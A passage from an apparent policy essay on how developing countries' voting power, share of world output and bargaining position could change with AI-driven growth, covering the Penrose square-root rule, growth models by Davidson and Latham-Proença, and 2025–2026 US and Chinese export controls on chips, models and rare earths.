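Woodward prefers the square root of population. India has about six times as many people as Nigeria, and under this rule it would get about two and a half times as many votes. Lionel Penrose published an argument for the rule in 1946. In a national election with N voters, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is roughly proportional to 1/√N. If a country's voting power in an international body is proportional to √N, the two effects cancel, and each citizen has the same small chance of deciding an international vote. The argument assumes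 that people vote independently in a close, fair election and that their government then follows the majority. In much of the world at least one of these assumptions is false, and without them the rule is only a reasonable compromise.

A double majority requires support from enough countries, representing enough people. The Global Justice Project proposes 55% of countries with 60% of the world's population, similar to a rule that the European Union uses for much of its legislation. This would prevent small states from outvoting most of humanity, and a few very populous ones from outvoting most states. However, each added condition makes a proposal easier to block. India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan have about 42% of the world's people, so together they could block any proposal. The richest fifth of the world could not do so by population alone, and might refuse to join. The Global Justice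 Project accepts that risk and would rather start without the United States or China than give up the rule.

The usual argument for weighting votes by contribution is that countries that put up most of the money will want a say in how an institution lends it, and may otherwise leave. Druschke and Nievas reply that rich countries have stayed in the UN even though their votes count no more than anyone else's and they now pay a larger share of GDP than poor countries do. This is weak evidence about a lender, because compulsory UN contributions come to less than 0.02% of world GDP and a country risks little by paying them. Their comparison with national democracy is more persuasive. Sweden gave richer taxpayers more votes until the early twentieth century, and in some municipalities one person held a majority of the votes. Few people would now defend that system on the grounds that richer people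 paid more tax.

Hilbrich considers a different defence, that states, like private individuals, may form a club on whatever terms they like. But national law protects outsiders from what private associations do, and nothing comparable protects countries from international associations. The IMF also does public work that affects everyone, such as keeping financial markets stable. Hilbrich suggests that differences in population and in how much countries are affected could both justify unequal votes.

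Weighting influence by how much a country is affected would favour the IMF's borrowers. Ethiopia's current programme is worth about $3.4 billion, or 850% of its quota, and Ethiopians have to live with the economic conditions attached to it. Germany is unlikely to need such a loan. But there is no neutral way to measure how affected a country is, the answer would change with every decision, and governments would exaggerate. Lenders are also affected because they provide the money, and they might provide less if borrowers set the terms of their own loans.

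Population is the natural comparison for a question about citizens' welfare because it counts a person in Addis Ababa the same as a person in Chicago. By that standard, developing countries are under-represented at the IMF, the World Bank and the Security Council, but not in the General Assembly. Using the size of the economy instead would not entirely remove the under-representation, since Vestergaard and Wade find that China, India and Indonesia have too few votes at the World Bank even by that measure.

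These ratios don't measure how much a country's people depend on the influence it still has. Ethiopia's share of IMF votes would be 0.09% whether or not its director could get the conditions of the $3.4 billion programme softened. Losing that influence could leave Ethiopians much worse off if the director could soften the conditions, but would not affect them otherwise.

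## How AI-driven growth could change countries' shares of world output

Low- and middle-income countries outside China have about two thirds of the world's people and produce about a fifth of its output at market exchange rates. Coefficient Giving's figures imply a combined output of about $22.7 trillion, out of a world total of roughly $115 trillion.

Developing countries' share looks much larger at purchasing-power parity (PPP), which corrects for the fact that most things cost less in poor countries. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 4.4% in emerging and developing economies, 1.9% in advanced economies and 3.4% in the world as a whole. The IMF weights countries by their output at PPP when it calculates these averages, so emerging and developing economies must produce about 60% of the total:

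0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 1.9 = 3.4

China accounts for about a third of that 60%, and the group also includes some fairly rich countries, such as Poland and Saudi Arabia.

GDP at market exchange rates better reflects what a government can do abroad, because it pays for imported vaccines and fighter jets at those rates, and foreign exporters care how much a country's people can spend on their goods. PPP is a better measure of how well citizens live and of what a government can do with its own people and materials, such as building roads. Converting an army's budget to dollars at market rates understates its strength if it pays local wages and buys its weapons at home. The IMF's quota formula blends the two measures, with more weight on market rates.

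Developing countries' share of world output is rising. The IMF expects emerging and developing economies to grow by 3.9% in 2026 and advanced economies by 1.8%, and it forecasts a slightly wider gap for 2031. For that share to fall, AI would therefore have to add at least 2 percentage points more to growth in advanced economies than in developing ones.

But China and India account for much of the rise. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), the other emerging and developing economies are on course to lose nearly a decade of progress towards rich-country incomes. Population growth can also raise a country's output without raising income per person. Latham-Proença notes in *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) that income per person fell by about 0.3% a year in sub-Saharan Africa between 2016 and 2024, and by 1.2% a year in Nigeria.

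### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson considers a much larger shift in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In recent history, economies have grown at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, one that is eight times the size of the other stays eight times its size.

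Davidson argues that this could change if AI and robots could do all cognitive and physical work. Output could then pay for more machine workers, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. A simple equation illustrates this:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the economy's starting size, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so larger economies grow faster.

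Take k = 0.01 and two economies of size 8 and 1. They start out growing at 8% and 1% a year. After 10 years their sizes are

8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40 and 1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11

The smaller economy has grown by 11%, but its share of the total has fallen from 11% to under 3%. Its people are still better off on average if the population has grown by less than 11%. By this time the larger economy is growing at 40% a year. The equation makes it infinitely large after 12.5 years, so the equation can describe only a limited period. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's production. He finds growth that fast plausible because machines might eventually double their numbers in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

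The equation treats each country as isolated, but countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The eightfold rise must apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since a 25% share can't grow eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so a poor country's prospects depend heavily on which bloc it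 can trade with.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could produce more advanced chips alone. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would be expensive, and considers a case in which every country's output falls to a third of its former level. But he does not think this would stop a determined leading country. If it had more than half of world output before the break, it would keep the same share afterwards, and if it was growing fast enough it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use its ability to manage without trade to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

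Losing two thirds of their income would be a disaster for people in a poor country who live on a few dollars a day, and an economy growing at 3% a year could not make up that loss in a few months.

Davidson considers the spread of technology a much more serious objection. Copying is easier than inventing, which helps explain why Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Foreign companies can also train their own models on the output of American ones, and buy robots and take them apart. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run.

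Davidson also expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if it leads in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Workers in Germany, for example, might use American AI systems to learn how to build robots with the machines they already have. Vietnam would benefit in the same way, but Mali would benefit much less because it has few factories to improve. This forecast is about where production happens, not who owns it. He asks whether American companies might take most of the profits or gradually buy up factories abroad. If they did, a country's share of world output would overstate both its people's income and its government's power.

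A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this would deter the bloc, because a shared ideology might keep it together. If a single country outgrew the rest instead, its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away.

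He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The argument about influence doesn't depend on such an extreme outcome, since developing countries could lose most of their share of world output long before any leader had nearly all of it.

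### What a ten-year delay would do

Latham-Proença's model, which supplies the numbers in Coefficient Giving's essay, produces a large loss of share without anyone trying to hold poor countries back. It treats production as a long list of tasks, such as driving trucks or filing taxes. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. If machines do a share f of the tasks, output is

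Y = (K / f)^f × (AL / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. While f is small, extra machines soon stop helping much, because people still have to do everything else. As f approaches 1 that limit disappears, and the economy can grow as fast as machines can produce more machines.

The central scenario assumes that frontier economies automate all remaining human tasks in 15 years. Automation follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing down when only the hardest tasks remain. The 15-year timeline is a rough guess that allows a few years for software and research and about another decade for factories, power supplies and logistics. Growth in frontier economies rises from 2% a year to 7.7% when machines have taken over half of these tasks, and to 18% at the end.

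The 18% comes from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their fully automated economy, people invest 56% of output in new machines, a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and 10% of the machines wear out:

0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18

That is a lot of investment. Latham-Proença calculates that if people invested only 25% of output, a dollar's worth of machines would have to produce 92 cents a year to give the same growth, even if the machines wore out half as fast.

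Developing countries follow the same curve ten years later. On the blog ChatGDP, where the essay also appeared, Latham-Proença gives several reasons for this lag. Rich economies do more banking, law and software, which AI can automate first. Machines are expensive, and borrowers in poor countries pay higher interest rates. Automation also saves less where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year is worth buying if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. Robots are also of little use without reliable electricity and managers who can reorganise a firm around them.

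Apart from the difference in what countries produce, the model combines these reasons in one formula:

adoption lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in the poorer country as in the richer one, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about 10 years, because a tenfold fall in cost takes about 3.3 halvings.

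Some historical evidence supports a lag of this length. Latham-Proença relies on a study by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. Slow countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. But even after adopting these technologies, non-Western countries used them only 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and differences in intensity have grown over the past two centuries. The model adds a few years to the lag to allow for this.

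The table below follows from the model's equations and central assumptions. Incomes are averages per person, shown as multiples of today's level. The last column assumes that the rest of the world follows the frontier path and that populations grow at the same rate everywhere.

| Years from start | Income in frontier economies | Income in developing countries, ten-year lag | Income in developing countries, no lag | Developing countries' share of world output, ten-year lag |
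|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 20 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 6% |
| 25 | 22.6 | 5.2 | 25.7 | 5% |

With the lag, developing countries lose about three quarters of their share of world output, even though their average income rises fivefold. On Beckley's index, which squares income per person, their power relative to frontier economies would fall to about a nineteenth of its present level. The first step of the argument about influence therefore holds by a wide margin in this scenario.

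The essay's figure of about a fifth comes from comparing 5.2 with 25.7. The estimate on ChatGDP that shortening the lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion also compares two possible futures, rather than a future with today. The $42.6 trillion is the present value of extra income over the 25 years, or about $7,900 for each person now living in these countries.

At these values, influence would be very useful to a government if that influence could shorten the lag by even a few months. But most causes of the lag are domestic. More votes at the IMF would not change wages in Malawi or keep the electricity on in Nigeria, though a government with powerful allies might borrow more cheaply or get the best AI models more easily.

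The results depend heavily on the assumption of full automation. If machines take over only half of the remaining tasks, a ten-year lag leaves developing countries with about 57% of the income they would have had without the lag, compared with 20% under full automation. Faster technical progress can also help them. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the lag would shrink to five years, and incomes would end up at about 45% of their level without a lag.

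The model stops after 25 years, when the gap between frontier and developing economies is at its widest. If growth then stays at 18% everywhere, the gap stays the same. If the boom fades, it fades later in developing countries, so they catch up. If growth keeps accelerating, as in Davidson's equation, developing countries keep falling further behind.

### Countries that never catch up

All this assumes that developing countries eventually get the full benefit of AI. Rasmus Andersen, who wrote *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected to a draft of the essay, arguing that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Much of the world still lacks reliable electricity and makes little effective use of computers. AI may also close off low-wage exports, the usual route to catching up. Latham-Proença concedes in a reply on ChatGDP that the model is probably too optimistic about this.

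Suppose developing countries permanently stopped automating after completing half of the remaining tasks. Their incomes would eventually grow by about 8% a year, compared with 18% in frontier economies. Relative to the frontier, their income would halve about every seven years, and their share of world output would shrink towards zero. But their income would still double every eight or nine years, so even a country that never caught up could become rich by today's standards.

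Automating even half of all tasks would be hard for a country without reliable electricity. If AI changed little in a country's factories and farms, the country's growth would depend on what else it could produce and sell.

### Smaller estimates

The World Bank's forecasts are far more modest and imply that developing countries' share of world output will keep rising. When the World Bank (2026) released its annual development report in August, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that AI "has thrown developing economies a lifeline". The Bank thinks AI could let these economies make as much progress in a decade as they might otherwise make in a century, provided governments quickly improve electricity supply, internet access, skills and institutions.

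The claim about a century is mostly about expertise. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that training enough doctors, agricultural advisers and skilled officials can take generations, and argues that AI can bring some of their knowledge to people much sooner. In Ghana, for example, a text-message mathematics tutor gave pupils nearly an extra year's learning over eight months, for about $5 each. Benefits like this could improve people's lives considerably without much improving their country's position in the world economy.

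In the report's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. (Potential growth is the fastest an economy can keep growing without pushing up inflation.) The increase is three times as large in advanced economies, but developing countries, a group that includes China, still grow faster. An extra 0.8 percentage points a year would make developing countries' output about 8% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be, far less than a century's progress.

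The World Bank attributes about two thirds of the difference in productivity gains to developing countries' slower adoption of AI, and the rest to their having fewer jobs that AI can help with. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, but lower-income countries took about 20 years longer than rich ones to adopt computers and the internet widely. That is twice the lag in Latham-Proença's central scenario. The Bank sees a high probability that AI will increase inequality between countries.

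Workers in developing countries are in less immediate danger of losing their jobs to AI. Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and make another 16.2% more productive, while in high-income countries it could automate 14.2%. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) also gives IMF estimates of the share of jobs that AI could affect in any way: 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging and developing ones, and 26% in low-income countries.

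The jobs at risk may account for a larger share of growth than of employment. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology contributed 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. In South Asia, generative AI has already reduced monthly job advertisements by about 20% in the white-collar occupations where it can most easily replace people.

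Some economists expect AI to have hardly any effect on growth. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would raise productivity in the United States by 0.66% over a decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. His estimate now looks too low. The World Bank cites a study which found that AI had already raised American labour productivity by 2.2% in 2026, relative to a forecast from January 2020. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, and the pandemic makes a forecast from January 2020 hard to use as a baseline.

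Other estimates are higher than Acemoglu's but still small next to Latham-Proença's scenario. The World Bank puts the midpoint of published estimates at 0.6 percentage points a year and the more optimistic ones at about 1 point. For comparison, electricity may have added 0.9 points a year in Europe once factories had adopted it. In an IMF scenario with high adoption, AI adds about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years. If AI added 1 point to growth in rich countries and nothing in poor ones, developing countries' share of world output would still rise, because they already grow 2 points faster.

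The forecasts differ so much largely because they describe different technologies. Most of the smaller estimates are about AI that helps people with some of their tasks, while Latham-Proença considers what would happen if machines took over nearly all work, including physical work. Over the past five years, people who expected faster progress in AI have generally been more accurate. But the first step of the argument about influence depends on them also being right about the economy. If AI has only the effects that most economists expect, developing countries as a group will probably not lose relative power because of it.

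### When incomes would fall

None of these forecasts shows average incomes in developing countries falling, but Latham-Proença's model could not have shown a fall, because it only allows AI to add to growth. It assumes that income per person in these countries would grow by 2.5% a year without AI, and it leaves out trade, movements of capital and changes in export prices.

Developing countries' incomes rise even as their share of world output falls if AI eventually reaches their production, even late and only in part, and if they keep most of the growth they would have had without AI until then. In the table, their incomes rise by 28% in the first ten years, before AI has contributed anything. AI would have to wipe out all of that growth to leave the average person no better off after a decade.

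Many African countries have no such cushion. If income per person kept falling by 0.3% a year, as it recently has in sub-Saharan Africa, people would be about 3% poorer after waiting ten years for AI. If they then got the same boost as everyone else, their incomes would still be about 2.6 times today's after 25 years. Without the boost, they would be poorer than today and further behind the countries that got it.

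Incomes could fall further if a country lost its garment exports or call centres to automation while its own firms were still barely using AI. Investors might also move their money to frontier economies for higher returns, making loans more expensive for local firms. Latham-Proença cites work by Cristian Alonso and colleagues on how such capital flows could widen the gap between countries, and work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how AI could reduce poor countries' export earnings.

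The danger is greatest for a country that depends on one or two exports that machines can replace. On ChatGDP, Latham-Proença expects demand to grow for minerals, energy and tourism, but doubts that Ethiopia's garment industry will become more viable. A country with cobalt or copper may therefore earn more as AI spreads, while one that mainly sells cheap labour may earn less.

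## What developing countries bargain with, and how AI changes it

A country's share of world output is only a rough guide to its bargaining power, which also depends on what it has that foreign governments and companies want, and how easily they could get it elsewhere. AI will make some of these things more valuable and others much less valuable.

Most developing countries start from a weak bargaining position because they sell to a few large buyers. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, gives regional figures for 2024 that exclude exports from China and India. Developing countries in Latin America send 45.3% of their exports to the United States, and those in South Asia send 46.2% to the European Union. East Asia's exports are more evenly split, with 19.2% going to China and 17.9% to the United States. Sub-Saharan Africa sends 21.2% to China,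 18.7% to the European Union, 8.4% to India and 5.8% to the United States. These averages can mislead because Mexico, a very large exporter that sells mostly to the United States, accounts for much of the Latin American figure, and because a region with well-spread exports can still contain countries that each rely on one buyer.

The chapter argues that this kind of dependence can influence a government without anyone making a threat. Its example is the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on genetically modified organisms. Countries with closer ties to the European Union, which was wary of the technology, were more likely to ratify the protocol early, while those closer to the United States ratified later or not at all. Ratifying early may not have hurt a country's citizens, since farmers who sell to Europe benefit from rules that keep European buyers happy.

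### Workers, minerals and customers

Foreign companies use call centres in the Philippines because Filipino workers speak good English and cost much less than Americans. These companies could already move the work to India, and AI gives them another option that needs hardly any workers. This weakens the Philippines' position even before many jobs disappear, because a customer who could switch to a chatbot can insist on a lower price. The Philippines also sends many nurses and seafarers abroad, and they will be harder to replace until robots are much better.

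Minerals are a better bargaining asset. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, which is used in many rechargeable batteries. In February 2025, after the price had collapsed, the Congo suspended exports, and in October it allowed them again under quotas. The price more than doubled. So a poor country that supplies most of a mineral can raise its world price, though the Congo lost export revenue during the suspension and gave battery makers another reason to choose designs without cobalt.

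*AI's Political Impact* argues that raw materials are rarely enough to offset dependence on the major AI powers. Mining gives a country little bargaining power unless it can also process what it mines, and most developing countries can't. Some deposits are also too expensive to mine. Refineries in China process most of the Congo's cobalt, so the Congo would find it hard to replace its main customer. China is in a much stronger position with rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, because it refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

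AI probably makes the Congo's minerals more valuable, since data centres, robots and power grids need a lot of copper. But it could also make them easier to replace, by helping geologists find deposits elsewhere and chemists design batteries from more common materials.

Governments can also bargain with access to their consumers. Indonesia blocked sales of Apple's iPhone 16 in October 2024 because Apple had not met the country's rules on local investment, and lifted the ban in 2025 after Apple promised to invest far more than it had first offered. Apple had a good reason to settle because Indonesia has about 280 million people, and a much smaller country would probably have got nothing.

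AI companies have an additional reason to want users in developing countries, which have more than 80% of the world's people if China is included. They can spread their costs over more users, and each country that builds on their technology helps make their rules the standard. But they also care about how much customers can pay. If incomes grew several times as fast in frontier economies as in Indonesia, Indonesian customers would account for a shrinking share of a company's sales even as they got richer. Indonesia would also find it harder to sustain a ban on the best AI model than on a phone, because Indonesians could easily buy another phone but might have no good substitute for the model.

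### Data, sites and votes

AI developers want data on languages and populations that their models handle badly. Nigeria, with over 200 million people and more than 500 languages, has plenty. *AI's Political Impact* again doubts that this helps much. Data in developing countries is often scattered across government agencies and informal systems, and many language communities are too small to justify a specialised model. Nigeria's largest languages, with tens of millions of speakers each, may be exceptions. Data is also harder to withhold than copper, because a buyer who has a copy can keep using it. Companies can also keep collecting new data from people who use their products, with little government involvement.

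AI has made land with a good supply of electricity far more valuable. Johor, a state in southern Malaysia, is the fastest-growing data centre hub in Southeast Asia. American developers look abroad because, as Leicht notes, the United States has limited sites, turbines and public tolerance for data centres. Johor can't ask for too much before construction starts because developers could go to Thailand or Brazil instead. Its bargaining position improves afterwards because nobody can move the building or the power lines, but the owner can still remove the chips, which cost more than everything else. Some residents oppose the rapid expansion, and data centres have faced similar opposition in Brazil and Mexico.

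The bargaining power that comes with a vote can be short-lived. Pakistan's two-year term on the UN Security Council ends this month. During the term, governments seeking the nine votes needed to pass a resolution have needed Pakistan more than usual, though they could try other temporary members instead. Pakistan will still have a single vote in the General Assembly. AI doesn't change that, but it could make votes easier for frontier economies to buy, because an aid package that is expensive today would be trivial for a government several times as rich. Pakistan might then get more aid for the same vote. The major powers can also avoid votes by dealing with each other directly. In September the United States and China set up their own dialogue on advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

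### Who controls chips and frontier models

What a country can get for its assets also depends on how badly it needs what the other side has. For AI, that means advanced chips and the best models, most of which come from American companies. Here are the main restrictions on AI and its raw materials that the United States and China announced in 2025 and 2026, with their status in early December 2026:

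| Country | Measure | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips and some model weights (the AI Diffusion Rule) | January 2025 | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| United States | No foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Lifted on 30 June |
| United States | Licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | November 2026 | In force |
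| United States | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | November 2026 | In force |
| China | Licences for exports of seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| China | Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign products made with Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China | Controls on exports of 23 AI technologies | October 2026 | Proposed, with registration required meanwhile |

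The June order showed how quickly foreigners can lose access to a model. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order did not affect its other models, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a set of American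 organisations.

The June order took a new legal step by treating remote use of software as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the US Commerce Department had said the opposite in three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014. The order also covered every country, although one of its two legal grounds concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

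Influence seems to have made little difference at first, since Canadians lost access along with Kenyans. It may matter more when officials decide who regains access or who gets a new model first. Leicht points out that the first organisations allowed to use Mythos in April were all American, and that the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand the list.

Even a successful response to automation can increase a country's exposure to such decisions. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, is giving Claude to 50,000 of its employees and building products on it for clients, according to Anthropic. This may help the company survive the automation of outsourced work, but it also makes one of India's main export industries depend more on US government decisions.

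The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now matters more to developing countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued the rule and says the five countries on its list present an unusually high risk of chips being diverted to other users. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new licence if they meet reporting requirements, so an American company can fill a data centre in Johor with advanced chips more easily than a Malaysian company can.

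Johor's operators will also find it harder to serve both sides. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on the figure in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau also says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

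Many poorer countries are better off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required export licences almost everywhere. Some still need them because they fall into older American risk categories, such as countries under an arms embargo. For most of the others, money and electricity are probably bigger obstacles than export law.

China has had more success in bargaining over these restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed US licensing policy for certain chips in January 2026, letting companies ship up to half as much of a product to China and Macau as they ship to American users. China can withhold important minerals, while Malaysia has nothing comparable. China has suspended its wider rare-earth controls for short periods while the two sides negotiate, most recently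 in an extension reported in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, except for military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### Open-weight models as a substitute

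The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download, modify and run it. No government can easily take back a copy that someone in Lagos has downloaded. Chinese companies produce many of the best open-weight models, and low prices have helped them win users abroad.

Beijing could restrict future releases. In July it was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping called for openness, but also for security and control. Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

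The rules that China proposed on 16 October are fairly lenient towards open models. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) exempts technology that developers have already made public, and the proposed controls do not cover people who use Chinese AI through an app or website. A ministry spokesperson told CCTV News (2026) that companies publishing new open models would get licences almost automatically, and that China supports the Global South in building AI capacity. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, have already completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). But a Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear it could stop the flow of open models if it wanted to.

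A country also needs hardware to run open-weight models. *AI's Political Impact* points out that using them on a large scale requires either data centres built with chips that the major powers control or cloud companies, many of them based in those powers. Chips that a country already owns keep working after a new export rule, and a tutoring service that runs on text messages needs far fewer of them than a large software industry does. Open-weight models therefore protect modest public services well, but they give much less protection to a country that wants to expand quickly and can't get a licence for more chips. China makes AI chips too, but a country that switched to them would mostly come to depend on China instead.

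### Self-sufficiency and the permanent periphery

Some governments want to reduce their dependence by building their own models, chips and data centres, a policy often called AI sovereignty. *AI's Political Impact* warns that this could become a development trap. A national data centre still needs foreign hardware and software. Foreign courts may be able to obtain data kept in the country if a foreign company stores it. New chip makers struggle to match the costs of established ones, which produce on a huge scale.

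National data centres also create political problems. A private developer can go to another country when residents object, but a government that has promised a national data centre has to persuade them or pay for the delay. If many countries build separate systems, each loses the savings that come from sharing a large market, and small countries lose the most. The money spent on these systems could also have gone to clinics and schools.

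These objections apply mainly to attempts at complete self-sufficiency, which very few developing countries could afford. A small public computing centre running open-weight models would cost much less, and could keep a hospital's systems working through a cut-off like the one in June. The chapter itself recommends a middle course of using several suppliers and open models, and bargaining jointly with other countries.

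Leicht gives a different reason to be wary of self-sufficiency: it could leave a country on the "permanent periphery". Leicht expects American companies and officials to favour trusted customers in order to stop rivals from training models on the output of American ones, prevent misuse, and save scarce computing power for buyers at home. Customers with early access would use it to improve their products and research, so even a two-month lag could become a large disadvantage. Weaker models might be good enough for many purposes, but not for cyber defence or financial trading, where how good a model needs to be depends on what the other side is using. Countries without the best AI would still face its harms, because criminals could use it against them and foreign companies could use it to undercut their exporters.

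A government might respond by protecting its own AI companies. Other businesses would then have to use worse AI, which would make them less competitive, and they would ask for protection too. Eventually the country would have an inferior version of what the leading AI countries already had, and little that those countries wanted to buy.

Leicht accepts that people in such a country would still grow richer, which is close to Tax Geek's position. The two differ mainly over how bad it is to fall behind and how much a country could have gained by staying near the frontier.

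Leicht focuses mostly on "middle powers", which have advanced economies but no frontier AI. Low- and middle-income countries have a harder task in many ways, but Leicht thinks they are somewhat less likely to make this mistake, because most of them have no strategically vital assets to misuse. Mali, for example, has little comparable to the machine-making skill that Japan could waste on a protected home market. But countries without such assets also have little to offer in exchange for access. Some developing countries do have them. The Congo has cobalt, and Leicht mentions India's biotech production as something that frontier economies might continue to need.

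Leicht proposes that countries could offer sites, electricity, funding or political support for American-owned data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. He argues that the United States would find such a deal hard to break because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. Malaysia is an obvious candidate, but hosting an American company's chips doesn't by itself give Malaysians any right to use the models that run on them. Malaysia would have to negotiate that right separately, and it would want some protection against another order like the one in June.

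### Rivalry between the United States and China

A government that can turn to China has a better outside option when it negotiates with the United States, and vice versa. In Nash's bargaining model, a better outside option gets the government a better deal even if it never switches. Rivalry between the two powers could therefore make unaligned countries more valuable, and partly make up for their falling share of world output.

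The United States and China are both trying to win customers. The American AI Exports Program, which began in July 2025, promotes packages of American hardware, software and services to allies. China has financed communications networks, undersea cables and data centres through its Digital Silk Road since 2015, and had reportedly spent $79 billion on it by 2019, according to the World Bank. Switching from one country's technology to the other's is expensive, so a government is likely to get the best offers before it commits to either.

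Competition can also help countries that have no bargaining power. American companies now have to compete with cheaper Chinese models that customers can run on their own computers. A clinic in Mali can benefit from that, although neither the United States nor China needed to win over Mali's government.

The evidence from Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI, is harder to interpret. Of the 14 countries that had signed its declaration by August 2026, only India and the Philippines are developing countries. *AI's Political Impact* finds that the signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade, while the United States depends less on them as customers. But it gives these figures only for signatories, and many countries that didn't sign also rely on the United States.

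India's signature could support either view. India has traditionally avoided alliances, so the United States may have valued its support and offered something for it. But the United States is India's largest export market, and India may have felt refusing was too risky. Signing doesn't guarantee good treatment. Singapore signed, and the Bureau still put it on the November list.

A country that plays the two powers against each other may end up with chips, software and cloud services that don't work well together and come with conflicting legal requirements. Either power may also punish the country for helping the other, as the Bureau's warning about import restrictions suggests. The strategy works best for countries that both powers want as partners, such as Indonesia or Brazil, and would be harder for a country like Mali.

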